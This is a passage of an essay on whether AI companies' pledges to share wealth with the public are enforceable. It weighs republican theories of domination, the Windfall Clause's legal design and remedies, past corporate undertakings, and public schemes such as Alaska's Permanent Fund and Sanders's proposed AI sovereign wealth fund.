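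Simpson thinks the slave is dominated even if all three masters are kind. Lovett and Pettit reply that this depends on facts he leaves out, because a group can interfere only if its members would know that they all wanted to and know how to do it together. Three companies whose executives met regularly and used the same contract terms might meet those conditions, but three that had never discussed their funds probably wouldn't.

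Companies could also cut their payments one after another, each because its rivals already had. On Lovett and Pettit's view, this would not be domination by a group, because no group would have decided anything, but the woman would still be unable to pay her rent.

### Does only the probability matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that non-domination is not a separate kind of freedom. They think republicans' worry about a master's power is really a worry about how likely he is to interfere. William Paley had made a similar point by 1785. In the town, there is no chance the board will cancel the payments, so on this view the clause doesn't make the residents any less free.

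Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. The possibility *that* someone will one day gain power over you should worry you only as far as it is likely. But if it is possible *for* someone to interfere with you whenever they choose, you are already under their power, however unlikely they are to use it. Lovett and Pettit add that they do care about probability, in that they want protection that would probably work if the powerful person turned hostile, even if that is very unlikely to happen.

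The two residents have the same 95% chance of payment, but one relies on the directors' goodwill and the other on a contract. If the directors turned hostile, only the second could expect her money. Carter and Kramer could say that the 95% already allows for hostile directors, so a further discount would count that risk twice. I think they are right about the money. But the first resident may have a 95% chance only because she takes care not to annoy the directors, just as the slave avoids a whipping by managing his master's moods. Carter and Kramer could count that caution as a loss of freedom too, since a resident who spoke her mind would probably suffer for it. The two sides would then often object to the same schemes for different reasons.

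Some republicans give probability a larger role. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, discusses members of racial and sexual minorities who fear rogue police officers or harassers. She argues that their freedom can sometimes depend on what it is reasonable to believe about the risk. Residents who cannot see what happens in the boardroom may have good reason to doubt a pledge that is in fact certain to be kept.

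### Can anyone escape domination?

Simpson's wider objection is that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines a strong young Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, drawing water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for this. In his example, the villagers have since all rejected the caste system, and the Dalit draws water without thinking of danger, but only the villagers' beliefs prevent them from attacking him together. Simpson argues that if a master's good intentions don't make a slave free, the villagers' don't make the Dalit free either, and that the same is true of anyone who lives among other people. Republicans can't deny that unorganised groups have such powers, because they rely on the people's power to rise up against a bad government.

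If Simpson is right, an AI company could say that everyone already depends on the restraint of others, so depending on its board is not unusual. Moen's *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2023) lists several other writers who have argued that republican freedom is impossible.

Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her together, but two strangers who both wanted to wouldn't know this about each other, and it would be dangerous to ask. They could become a threat, but they aren't one yet. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the American South in the early 20th century dominated a Black customer even if they let him stay, because they all knew that if one of them told him to leave, the rest would help to throw him out.

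An AI company is more like those customers than like the jogger's neighbours. It has a board, a bank account and a procedure for making decisions, so it could stop the payments at its next meeting. Domination comes in degrees, and the town can remove this source of it by deleting a clause, even if Simpson is right that nobody can escape every possible mob.

### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

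Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. He argues that people object to ranking below another person, and that someone can rank below another because she has less influence, receives less respect, or is open to the other's interference. This explains a case that is difficult for Pettit. A rich founder who chooses which sick children to help interferes with nobody, but the parents who compete for his attention are plainly not his equals.

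Not all inferiority is objectionable. In *Relations of Inferiority*, Icardi gives the example of a student, who may have no complaint about ranking below a teacher. According to Kolodny, an unequal relationship is less troubling if it is brief, limited in scope or easy to leave. On that view, a single cheque for $3,000 is fairly harmless, while a lifelong income that depends on a few founders is not.

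Kolodny thinks a person can rank below other people but not below an organisation, so any complaint would have to be against the company's founders or directors, not the company itself. Pettit objects that, on Kolodny's account, the powerful could remove the problem simply by taking the right attitude. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If he regretted that power and never used it, Kolodny would have little to object to, but Nora would still need his permission. I find Pettit more convincing about payments that people live on, and Kolodny about gifts they could do without.

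### Private money and public decisions

Critics of philanthropy raise a related problem that arises even if donors never take anything back. In *Just Giving*, the political scientist Rob Reich treats large-scale giving as a way to turn private wealth into public influence. Voters cannot remove a foundation's board, the foundation may last for ever, and tax relief helps to pay for it. Reich (2018) recalls in *Book Forum on Reich's Just Giving* that John D. Rockefeller tried and failed to get Congress to authorise the Rockefeller Foundation, at a time when prominent people were deeply suspicious of such power.

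The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings says in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* that donors often have a paternalistic relationship with the people they mean to help. Her *Benevolent giving and the problem of paternalism* (2019) argues that donors may fail to respect people if they act as though entitled to pursue their own idea of the good as far as possible. An AI company might do this by paying for displaced workers to retrain when most of them would rather have the cash. Blunt's *The Gates Foundation, global health and domination* (2022) makes a republican case against cross-border philanthropy, where the people affected may not share a government with the donor.

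A defender of the OpenAI Foundation could say that its $25 billion may cure diseases that governments have neglected, and that patients won't care who chose those diseases. That is a strong reason to want the money spent, but it doesn't justify letting the Foundation's board alone decide which diseases come first. Saunders-Hastings has proposed milder remedies than abolishing foundations. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Doing Good and Doing Well*, she suggests limiting tax relief to grants without conditions and is sympathetic to raising the 5% minimum payout for private foundations.

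Other writers have applied similar ideas to AI itself. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues for republican liberty in AI, using Pettit's idea of "antipower", which people have when they can exert power in return over the institutions that govern their lives. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) accepts that companies should not help unverified strangers make a pathogen, but objects that somebody is settling such trade-offs out of sight, when a free people should choose them openly. Funds for the public raise the same question, since someone has to decide who gets paid and for what.

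### What a benefit scheme would need

Republican theorists disagree about what it takes to control power. Lovett thinks it is enough that rules known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it. Pettit thinks the people affected must share in controlling it. Suppose the firm wrote an irrevocable trust deed that paid each resident $3,000 and let a trustee sue for the money. That would be a secured entitlement under the five-part test, and it would probably satisfy Lovett. It might not satisfy Pettit, because the test requires only that the firm be unable to change the terms alone, not that the residents had any say in them.

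On either view, the scheme would need published rules about who qualifies, how much they get and when the amount can change. A resident whose payment stopped should be told why and be able to appeal to a body the firm doesn't control. To satisfy Pettit, the residents would also need an equal say in choosing the trustees and amending the rules. For AI, the herder in Kenya would need that say too. If the US government alone controlled the fund, she would depend on American officials instead of an American company. Roman republicans distinguished domination by private parties (*dominium*) from domination by the state (*imperium*), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination explains.

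Republican theorists have the same worry about welfare officials at home. Many therefore favour an unconditional basic income, which leaves officials little to decide. Taylor's competing charities are an alternative, so the theory doesn't require the state to run the scheme. A fund set up by statute could also satisfy it.

The theory also doesn't give each resident a veto, since anyone with a veto could dominate the others. Trustees may use their judgement, much as the US central bank does, provided their goals are publicly known and they answer to the public for pursuing them. The theory doesn't require proof that the firm's directors are greedy. Nor does it, by itself, require the firm to share its profits. A firm that paid the residents nothing but let them decide how much risk it could take would dominate them less than one that paid them $3,000 each and decided everything itself.

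## Can a contract make an AI benefit pledge binding?

OpenAI replaced its profit cap, and Anthropic will own the fund that holds the public's shares. A company that wanted to rule out changing its mind could sign a contract with an outside party. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known design. A company that signs agrees to give away a rising share of its yearly profits once they pass set fractions of world output. It owes the money to a "distributor", an organisation that spends it for humanity's benefit.

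### What would a company owe?

The proposed rates are only illustrative and work like income tax brackets. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose a company's profits before tax are 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
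| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

The company would owe $250.8 billion for the year, about 10% of its profits. That is about $31 for each of the world's eight billion people, or about $2,500 each for 100 million people who had lost their jobs.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1% rate, and they found no company in history that would have reached the 20% rate. They included the 1% bracket partly because a company that has been making small payments for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

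### Does a promise bind if nobody pays for it?

English and American courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A gift to humanity seems to lack it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor could take on duties in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's donations, which would make the clause an ordinary contract.

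American law also makes promises to charities easier to enforce. The Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of the law, gives the example of a donor who promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. The university has continued its fundraising campaign, so the estate owes the rest. California and New York are stricter and require the charity to have acted on the promise, but setting up a distributor would probably count as doing so.

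In England a company can bind itself to make a gift by signing a deed. But if the recipient gave nothing in return, the courts will award only damages and won't order the company to keep its promise. A real exchange is therefore safer, and it is easy to arrange.

### May the directors agree to it?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may donate its money only if the gift is reasonable and serves the company's interests. Delaware courts have used the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. A company that owed half of its profits above the pledge's top threshold could have to give away far more than 10%.

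O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the decision by its expected cost on the day the directors sign. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, but they could still have been reasonable pay in 2005 because nobody knew they would be worth so much.

"The Windfall Clause" estimates what a binding pledge would cost a company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted for the long wait, the estimate is $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in comparable dollars. The paper's formula discounts slightly too steeply, and the standard one for a 10% rate gives about $1.1 billion, but a large company could afford either amount.

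Shareholders who disagreed would have about three years to sue. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a Delaware court held that this period starts when the parties sign a contract and does not restart with each payment. Shareholders who waited for the windfall would therefore be too late, so the deadline would protect the public, although a deadline defeated Musk's case against OpenAI. Directors of public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have an even stronger defence, since they may openly weigh the public's interests.

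### Who could sue?

The distributor could sue because it is a party to the contract, but a herder in Kenya could sue only if the contract or the distributor's own rules gave her that right. Enforcement therefore depends largely on who runs the distributor. If the company chose its board, the board might release the company from the debt, much as OpenAI's non-profit gave up its claim to the excess profits.

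O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a "Windfall Trust" as one possible distributor, with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Beneficiaries could hold the trustees to their legal duties, though nobody has worked out how to run a trust for eight billion people. For a charitable fund, O'Keefe and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal to give an outside party a contractual right to monitor the managers and sue them. Manne thinks state attorneys general have little incentive to police charities well.

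### What could a court order?

If a company has earned a windfall and refuses to pay, a court can order it to pay the sum due. A remedy is harder to find if the company breaks the contract before the windfall arrives, for instance by selling its most promising AI to a buyer that hasn't signed it. A law student examined this problem under English law in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*.

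The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages. When a claimant has lost only a chance of being paid, the court estimates how good the chance was, but ignores the chance if it was no more than "remote speculation". A judge who thinks trillion-dollar profits are fanciful might award almost nothing. The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Courts often refuse such an order when they think money is an adequate substitute, and they won't make a company break a later contract with an innocent buyer.

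Even a company that already owes the money has an incentive to fight in court. If it owes $250.8 billion and thinks it has a 40% chance of losing, refusing to pay costs about $100 billion on average, plus legal fees. If it loses, it mostly just pays what it already owed. Damage to its reputation or interest on the debt might change the calculation.

The student suggests three main repairs:

- A panel of experts, chosen in advance, could estimate how likely the windfall was. The company would probably insist on including sceptics.
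- The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic possibility. The student thinks an English court would probably strike this out as a penalty, because it could lead to enormous damages.
- The company could promise a special class of shares. Courts are more willing to order someone to hand over a thing that money cannot replace.

The student warned that this analysis might contain mistakes and recommended asking an experienced barrister. Parts of it may also be out of date, because a judge would find it harder to dismiss a windfall as speculation now that investors value Anthropic at about $1 trillion. But the 20% rate would start at annual profits of $1.2 trillion, which is more than Anthropic's May valuation.

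A company with a windfall would also be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might bribe or threaten officials, or overwhelm the distributor in court. They suggest that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and share with it any AI that would give the company an advantage in litigation. These terms are sensible, but the distributor would need a working court to enforce them too.

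### How could a company escape?

Some ways of avoiding the pledge are easy to block. The contract can count the profits of the whole group, including any that the company moves to a subsidiary. The company can't lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because American company law requires it to allow for its debts. Moving abroad would not cancel the contract, although a court judgment is worth little if the company's assets are in a country that won't enforce it. The company can't amend the terms without the distributor's agreement.

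Sales are more difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the sale price counts as profit, so a company gains nothing by selling its AI for what it is worth. The student answers with a case in which outsiders don't know the value of what is sold. A large shareholder privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder gets the company to sell the division to a second company in exchange for shares, which then go to the first company's shareholders. If the windfall comes, those shareholders keep most of it, and the distributor has to prove what the division was worth and that both sides acted in bad faith.

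A company could also reduce what it owes by splitting up. Two independent companies with profits of $1.2 trillion each would owe $10.8 billion apiece, or $21.6 billion in total, instead of the $250.8 billion the undivided company would owe. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind the successors and base their payments on their combined profits, perhaps for decades after they became rivals.

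### Has any AI company signed?

No major AI company has announced that it has signed a Windfall Clause, although OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020) resolved as "No" in early 2025, after forecasters had put the chance at 1%.

One likely reason is that investors would prefer a rival that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and suggest paying in shares instead of cash, so that the company could still offer new investors a prior claim on its profits. A former equity analyst says paying in shares makes little difference, because investors would still expect to give up part of the windfall.

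Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021) are more optimistic in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their model, companies racing to build AI take more risks when winning is worth more. A windfall clause makes the race less dangerous by sharing the prize, so companies often gain by joining, and they rarely want to leave after learning how capable their rivals are. If that is right, the clause could protect people from some of the risk as well as share the gains. But the result comes from a model, and no real company has yet behaved this way.

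Work on the idea has since moved away from contracts. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a planned fund that would belong to all of humanity and pay the most economically vulnerable people first. In late 2024, the institute was turning the project into a separate non-profit. The Windfall Trust has since published a collection of policies for governments, described in its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*. It also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a public consultation about AI wealth, described in *Built on Shared Knowledge*. These projects may help governments prepare, but they don't give anyone a claim against an AI company.

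The public stakes that American politicians discussed in 2026 were no closer to a contract. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for them.

### Three arrangements that companies did accept

In 2009 the American food company Kraft was trying to buy the British chocolate maker Cadbury. Kraft said it believed it could keep open Cadbury's Somerdale factory, near Bristol, which was due to close. In February 2010, a week after winning control, Kraft announced that the factory would close. The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, criticised Kraft for making the statement without reasonable grounds, but Kraft had made no promise that the workers could enforce.

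The Panel tightened its rules in 2011, and since 2015 it has distinguished statements of intention from binding "post-offer undertakings". An undertaking must be precise, last for a stated period and not depend on the directors' judgement. The Panel can appoint someone to monitor compliance and can ask a court to enforce the undertaking. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought the chip designer ARM in 2016, it undertook to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and at least double the British workforce within five years. The workforce roughly doubled. In March 2022, six months after the undertakings expired, ARM announced plans to cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, with most of the losses in Britain and the United States. SoftBank may have wanted to expand ARM anyway, so the case is better evidence that a company will accept precise terms than that those terms affected its decisions.

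When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a less precise arrangement, under which an independent board chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts that in 2021 the board announced it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of Unilever investments in response, and within six months Unilever's shares had fallen by more than a fifth. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent. The board went to court, but a federal judge refused to block the deal because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides later settled,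 and Unilever has since spun off its ice cream business.

The student feared an AI company would escape in much the same way, by transferring the valuable asset before a court could stop it. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted by Gioino, thinks the original arrangement was poorly thought out because the directors could cost Unilever a great deal and Unilever could not easily remove them. A distributor that only collects money would cause less conflict than a board that interferes in the business, but a company that owed it $250 billion a year would have at least as much reason to get rid of it.

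The third arrangement began with a dispute over bird flu. By early 2007 Indonesia had stopped sharing virus samples with the World Health Organization (WHO), objecting that companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the WHO's member states agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which any manufacturer that wants the samples must sign a contract with the WHO. Vaccine makers choose from a list of commitments that includes donating at least 10% of the vaccine they make during a flu pandemic and reserving at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices.

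Nobody knows whether the vaccine would arrive, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009 and the framework did not apply to COVID-19. A government might keep the doses made on its territory, as Australia did in 2009 when it required the manufacturer CSL to supply Australians before filling an American order. A government might also seize the profits of an AI company that had promised them to the world.

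The WHO obtained these contracts because it controlled access to something manufacturers needed. SoftBank wanted the British government and ARM's shareholders to welcome its bid, and Unilever wanted to buy Ben & Jerry's. AI companies have received investment, electricity and permission to build without signing a Windfall Clause, so they have had little reason to accept one.

### Would the clause pass the five-part test?

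| Part of the test | A signed Windfall Clause |
|---|---|
| Definite content | Yes for the yearly payment, if the contract defines profits carefully. Who receives the money depends on the distributor's rules. |
| Identified claimant | Yes, the distributor. |
| Forum | Yes, the court named in the contract. |
| Effective remedy | Doubtful. A court could order payment of a debt already due, but might do little about an earlier sale or a split. |
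| Terms the pledger cannot change alone | Yes, if the distributor is independent. |

A well-drafted clause would do better than Anthropic's fund on every part except the remedy, where both are weak. The OpenAI Foundation still has the advantage of already owning its shares. A company could come closer to that arrangement by giving the distributor bonds now that convert into shares if a windfall arrives, an option O'Keefe and colleagues mention. The distributor would then hold a security that courts are used to enforcing, but would still lose if the company sold its best AI too cheaply.

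### Is a promise credible if it costs almost nothing to make?

O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign early, while a windfall still looks unlikely. A company that sees little chance of ever paying may accept terms it would refuse once it expected the money.

Signing early costs so little that it is weak evidence of good intentions, but a contract can be credible without that evidence. A fire insurance policy is credible even though the premium is small and the fire will probably never happen, because the law makes the insurer pay and regulators make it hold reserves. Likewise, signing a benefit clause early doesn't make it less credible if courts can enforce it, though without enforcement it is no more reliable than any other unenforceable pledge.

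Signing is also no longer so cheap for the leading companies. If one of them had a 10% chance of owing $250.8 billion a year from 2036, the expected cost today would be about $106 billion at the same 10% discount rate. These figures are invented, but that cost is nearly a hundred times the corrected 2019 estimate, and directors would find it much harder to defend as a routine donation.

The clause is cheap for shareholders because a windfall is unlikely, but that also makes it less valuable to people exposed to AI's risks. At a 1% chance, the $31 a year is worth 31 cents, and the clause would pay nothing if AI did serious harm without making any company that rich. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the public can value distant payments more highly than impatient shareholders do, and may feel more secure even if no windfall comes. The first point is fair, and could make the 2060 payments worth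 much more to the public than to investors. But it does not make the payments more likely, so a company cannot tell shareholders that the clause will almost certainly cost them nothing and also tell the public that it makes up for the risk.

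## Can public ownership or law secure the public's share?

A Windfall Clause binds only a company that agrees to sign it, but a government can tax profits or take shares without the company's consent. Legislation therefore looks like the most direct way to turn a pledge into a secured entitlement. Alaska has run a public fund of this kind for half a century, and state law protects the money in the fund much better than the payments from it.

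### Alaska's fund and Alaska's dividend

In 1976, when Alaska was about to receive large oil revenues, its voters amended the state constitution to save some of the money. At least 25% of the state's income from mineral royalties, leases and similar sources goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and the state may use the fund's capital only for investments that earn income. Spending the capital would require another constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of each legislative house and a majority of voters.

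The amendment didn't mention a dividend. The legislature created one by statute in 1980, with larger payments for people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down as unequal treatment. In 1982 the state sent eligible residents $1,000 each instead. For decades, the state calculated the dividend by taking 21% of the fund's net income over the previous five years and dividing half of that equally among eligible residents.

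In 2016 Alaska's dividend formula called for about $1.36 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it and the legislature did not override him, so each eligible Alaskan received $1,022 instead of about $2,000. Walker said the veto was necessary if there were to be any dividends in future (AP, 2017).

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law", and Wielechowski argued that the dividend statute was such a law. He said the dividend should therefore be paid automatically and that a veto could not block it, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017).

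The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the Permanent Fund dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance, because its framers wanted each legislature and governor to control spending. The 1976 amendment that created the fund made an exception for money going into it but not for money coming out. One critic, quoted in Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, complained that a governor could now ignore "mandatory, statutory language that requires dividend payments".

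Recent dividends were $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The dividend was also $1,000 in 1982, but prices had more than tripled by 2025.

Alaskans thus have strong protection for the fund's capital but weak protection for their dividends. Walker's veto didn't touch the capital. The money he vetoed stayed in the fund's earnings account, and a later legislature could spend it on dividends or anything else. Once the legislature votes for a dividend and the governor lets it stand, an eligible Alaskan can claim her cheque, so she has something like a secured entitlement, but only for that year. Similarly, the OpenAI Foundation owns its shares outright, but nobody can demand a grant from it.

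Voters might reasonably want their representatives to choose between paying a dividend and funding schools and hospitals, since a guaranteed dividend would come first even in a year when oil prices collapsed. But a benefit that politicians can reduce whenever they need the money elsewhere is poor compensation for a risk people have already borne.

### What Sanders would take and what Congress would owe

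In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious American proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI-related sales, including chip makers, data centres, robotics firms and developers of large models. Each company would pay by issuing new shares to the government until the government owned half of it. If the company issued more shares later, it would owe the government enough of them to keep that stake at half. The OpenAI Foundation's stake and the one planned for Anthropic's fund have no such protection against dilution.

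A trust fund in the US Treasury would hold the shares, and seven commissioners would vote them. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could have a financial interest in the companies.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that 5% of the fund's value would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend that 5%. Congress would still have to vote for the money, and it could choose to spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cheques. Alaska's dividend works in much the same way, but the capital in Sanders' fund would be less secure because Congress could sell the shares or give them back by passing an ordinary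 law.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares. Sanders expects to rely on dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. To produce $350 billion a year, those dividends would have to equal 5% of the companies' value. Large American companies as a group pay less than 2%, and Anthropic plans to pay none.

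In June Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. If it did become law, companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to a warning from Congress's research service reported in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). They would presumably argue that a government must pay for what it takes, as in compulsory purchase law, and Sanders would answer that the transfer is a tax.

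### What the companies and the White House have discussed

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, with far fewer terms. Gardels quotes the whole passage describing it in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from, and did not specify who would control the fund.

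Gardels adds that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of the value of companies above a certain size, payable in shares. If the fund kept every share, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 28, matching Sanders's stake. But a legislature could end the tax in any year before then.

Altman has proposed that OpenAI and its American rivals each give up 5% of their shares, which would be a smaller and quicker transfer. He has discussed the idea with the Trump administration, reportedly with Alaska's fund as the model. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. If a fund held that stake and paid out 5% of its value each year, every American would get about $6 a year. Adding 5% of Anthropic at its May valuation would raise the payment to about $13.

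The talks over a government stake in OpenAI had gone on for more than a year without producing any terms, The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* described them as still "conceptual" and noted that the plan might require an act of Congress. President Trump has said that the public could become "a partner" in AI. Vice President JD Vance says Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Under pre-distribution, people would own part of the industry from the start rather than receive some of its profits afterwards.

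President Trump ordered the creation of a national wealth fund in February 2025, which *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs* discusses, but The Center Square reported that no fund existed by June 2026. The government now owns 10% of the chip maker Intel, as a speaker points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. That stake is worth tens of billions of dollars, but it gives Americans no claim to a payment.

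A government can also collect part of AI's profits through taxes, without owning shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on data centres, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Dario Amodei wrote in June that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

| Scheme | Who would own the assets? | Who would be paid? | Who could end the payments? |
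|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund (operating) | The state | Eligible residents, equally | The legislature or governor, in any year |
| Sanders bill (in committee) | A US Treasury trust fund | People in the United States, in cash or services | Congress, by repealing the law or not voting for the money |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (proposal) | Unspecified | "Every citizen" | Unspecified, but Congress if a federal law created it |
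| 5% from each developer (in talks) | A shared fund, on terms not yet set | The American public | Any party, until there is an agreement |
| Warren's tax (proposal) | The Treasury would receive the revenue | Whoever Congress chose | Congress |

### Can a law bind the people who make laws?

Replacing a company's pledge with a law may not secure the public's share, because legislatures break promises too. Congress let the programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports lapse, and Alaska's politicians halved a dividend that their own statute prescribed.

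This objection complicates the five-part test, one part of which is whether the pledger can change the terms alone. A law requiring an AI company to pay would pass that part, because the company cannot repeal it. But once the company has handed over its shares and Congress has promised to pay the public, Congress is the pledger, and it can change the terms unless the Constitution prevents it.

Congress could still make the payments much harder to stop. Under the Alaskan and Sanders designs, people get nothing unless politicians vote for it each year. Social Security, the American public pension, instead pays retired people every month unless Congress changes the law. The Supreme Court held in 1960 that workers have no property right in future benefits, so Congress may cut them, but only in a public vote that pensioners will remember. An AI dividend set up this way would be safer than Alaska's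 and wouldn't need a constitutional amendment.

Congress could go further and give the shares to individuals. Amodei mentions "universal capital accounts". If these put shares in each person's name, a later government taking them back would be taking private property. But the owners could sell in a bad year or buy something else at the wrong time, and people born later would need shares from somewhere. A common fund avoids those problems but leaves its owners more dependent on politicians.

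Under public ownership, citizens can at least vote out the politicians who control their assets. For republicans, who care about non-domination as well as money, that is a real improvement on control by a company's board, though one vote in a large country gives each citizen little control.

### A regulator that owns shares

A government that owns part of the AI industry gains when the industry grows, and so do its voters if they receive the dividends. Under Sanders's estimate, a safety rule that reduced the value of AI companies by 10% would cost each American about $100 a year. The regulator would then have the same reason as the town's residents to avoid awkward questions about safety. Tom's Hardware noted that news of Altman's 5% plan came days after Washington had delayed one of OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that the two were connected, but people will constantly suspect such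 a connection if a government both delays models and owns shares in the company that makes them.

Governments already have some of this incentive because they tax profits, but shares would also give them votes. The Nation (2026) argues that public officials could use votes and board seats to steer companies. Sanders's commissioners would have to promote public safety and worker welfare as well as the fund's solvency, and the directors they appointed could put those goals ahead of profit without being sued. With half the votes, the commissioners could block most decisions that need a majority of shareholder votes.

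How well this works depends on the size of the stake. Five per cent of OpenAI would give the government little control, but a payment of $6 a year is also too small to turn many voters against a safety rule. Owning half of every company would give the government far more control, but it would also give voters a much stronger reason to oppose such rules. Spreading the fund's money across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, would weaken that reason, because the payments would depend less on any one company avoiding regulation.

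### What a company's support is worth

Companies can cite their support for such laws as evidence that they mean to share. But nobody has received any money because of this support, and a company can support public funds in general while opposing every particular bill. Sanders told reporters that the companies' ability to spend money against their political opponents hinders his conversations with the companies.

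Companies that help to write a law may also weaken it. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* warns that rules written with leading AI firms may protect those firms from smaller competitors. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, giving up half the company would cost its shareholders about $383 billion more than giving up 5%, so they would benefit from a mild law that prevented a severe one.

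Even so, a company's support has some value because it may make a law more likely to pass. OpenAI has also carried out the part of its April announcement that depended only on itself, an offer of research grants. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced awards to 14 projects in August. OpenAI could also act alone on its shares, by signing a contract now to transfer 5% to any public fund that met stated conditions, whatever its rivals did. If its contribution depends on every other developer's, one developer's refusal could leave the public with nothing.

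### The people outside the country

Even a perfectly secure American fund would exclude about 96% of the people exposed to the risk, such as a herder in Kenya. Sanders's bill covers people "in the United States", while OpenAI's proposal covers citizens, so a Canadian engineer living in Seattle might qualify under the bill but not under OpenAI's proposal.

This is hard to reconcile with the bill's own reasoning. Its findings describe AI as a product of "humanity's collective intelligence" and conclude that the wealth "must benefit humanity", which includes Kenyan writers. American politicians are unlikely to propose dividing the $350 billion among all eight billion people, because each person would receive about $44 a year and Americans would lose more than 95% of their payment.

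A defender of national funds could say that governments properly look after their own people first, and that Kenya is free to do the same. This argument works tolerably well for oil, because countries with oil can each set up a fund like Alaska's. But frontier AI companies are concentrated in very few countries. Kenya can tax what OpenAI sells there, but it has little power over what the company earns elsewhere. An accident could also harm Kenyans who had never bought anything from OpenAI.

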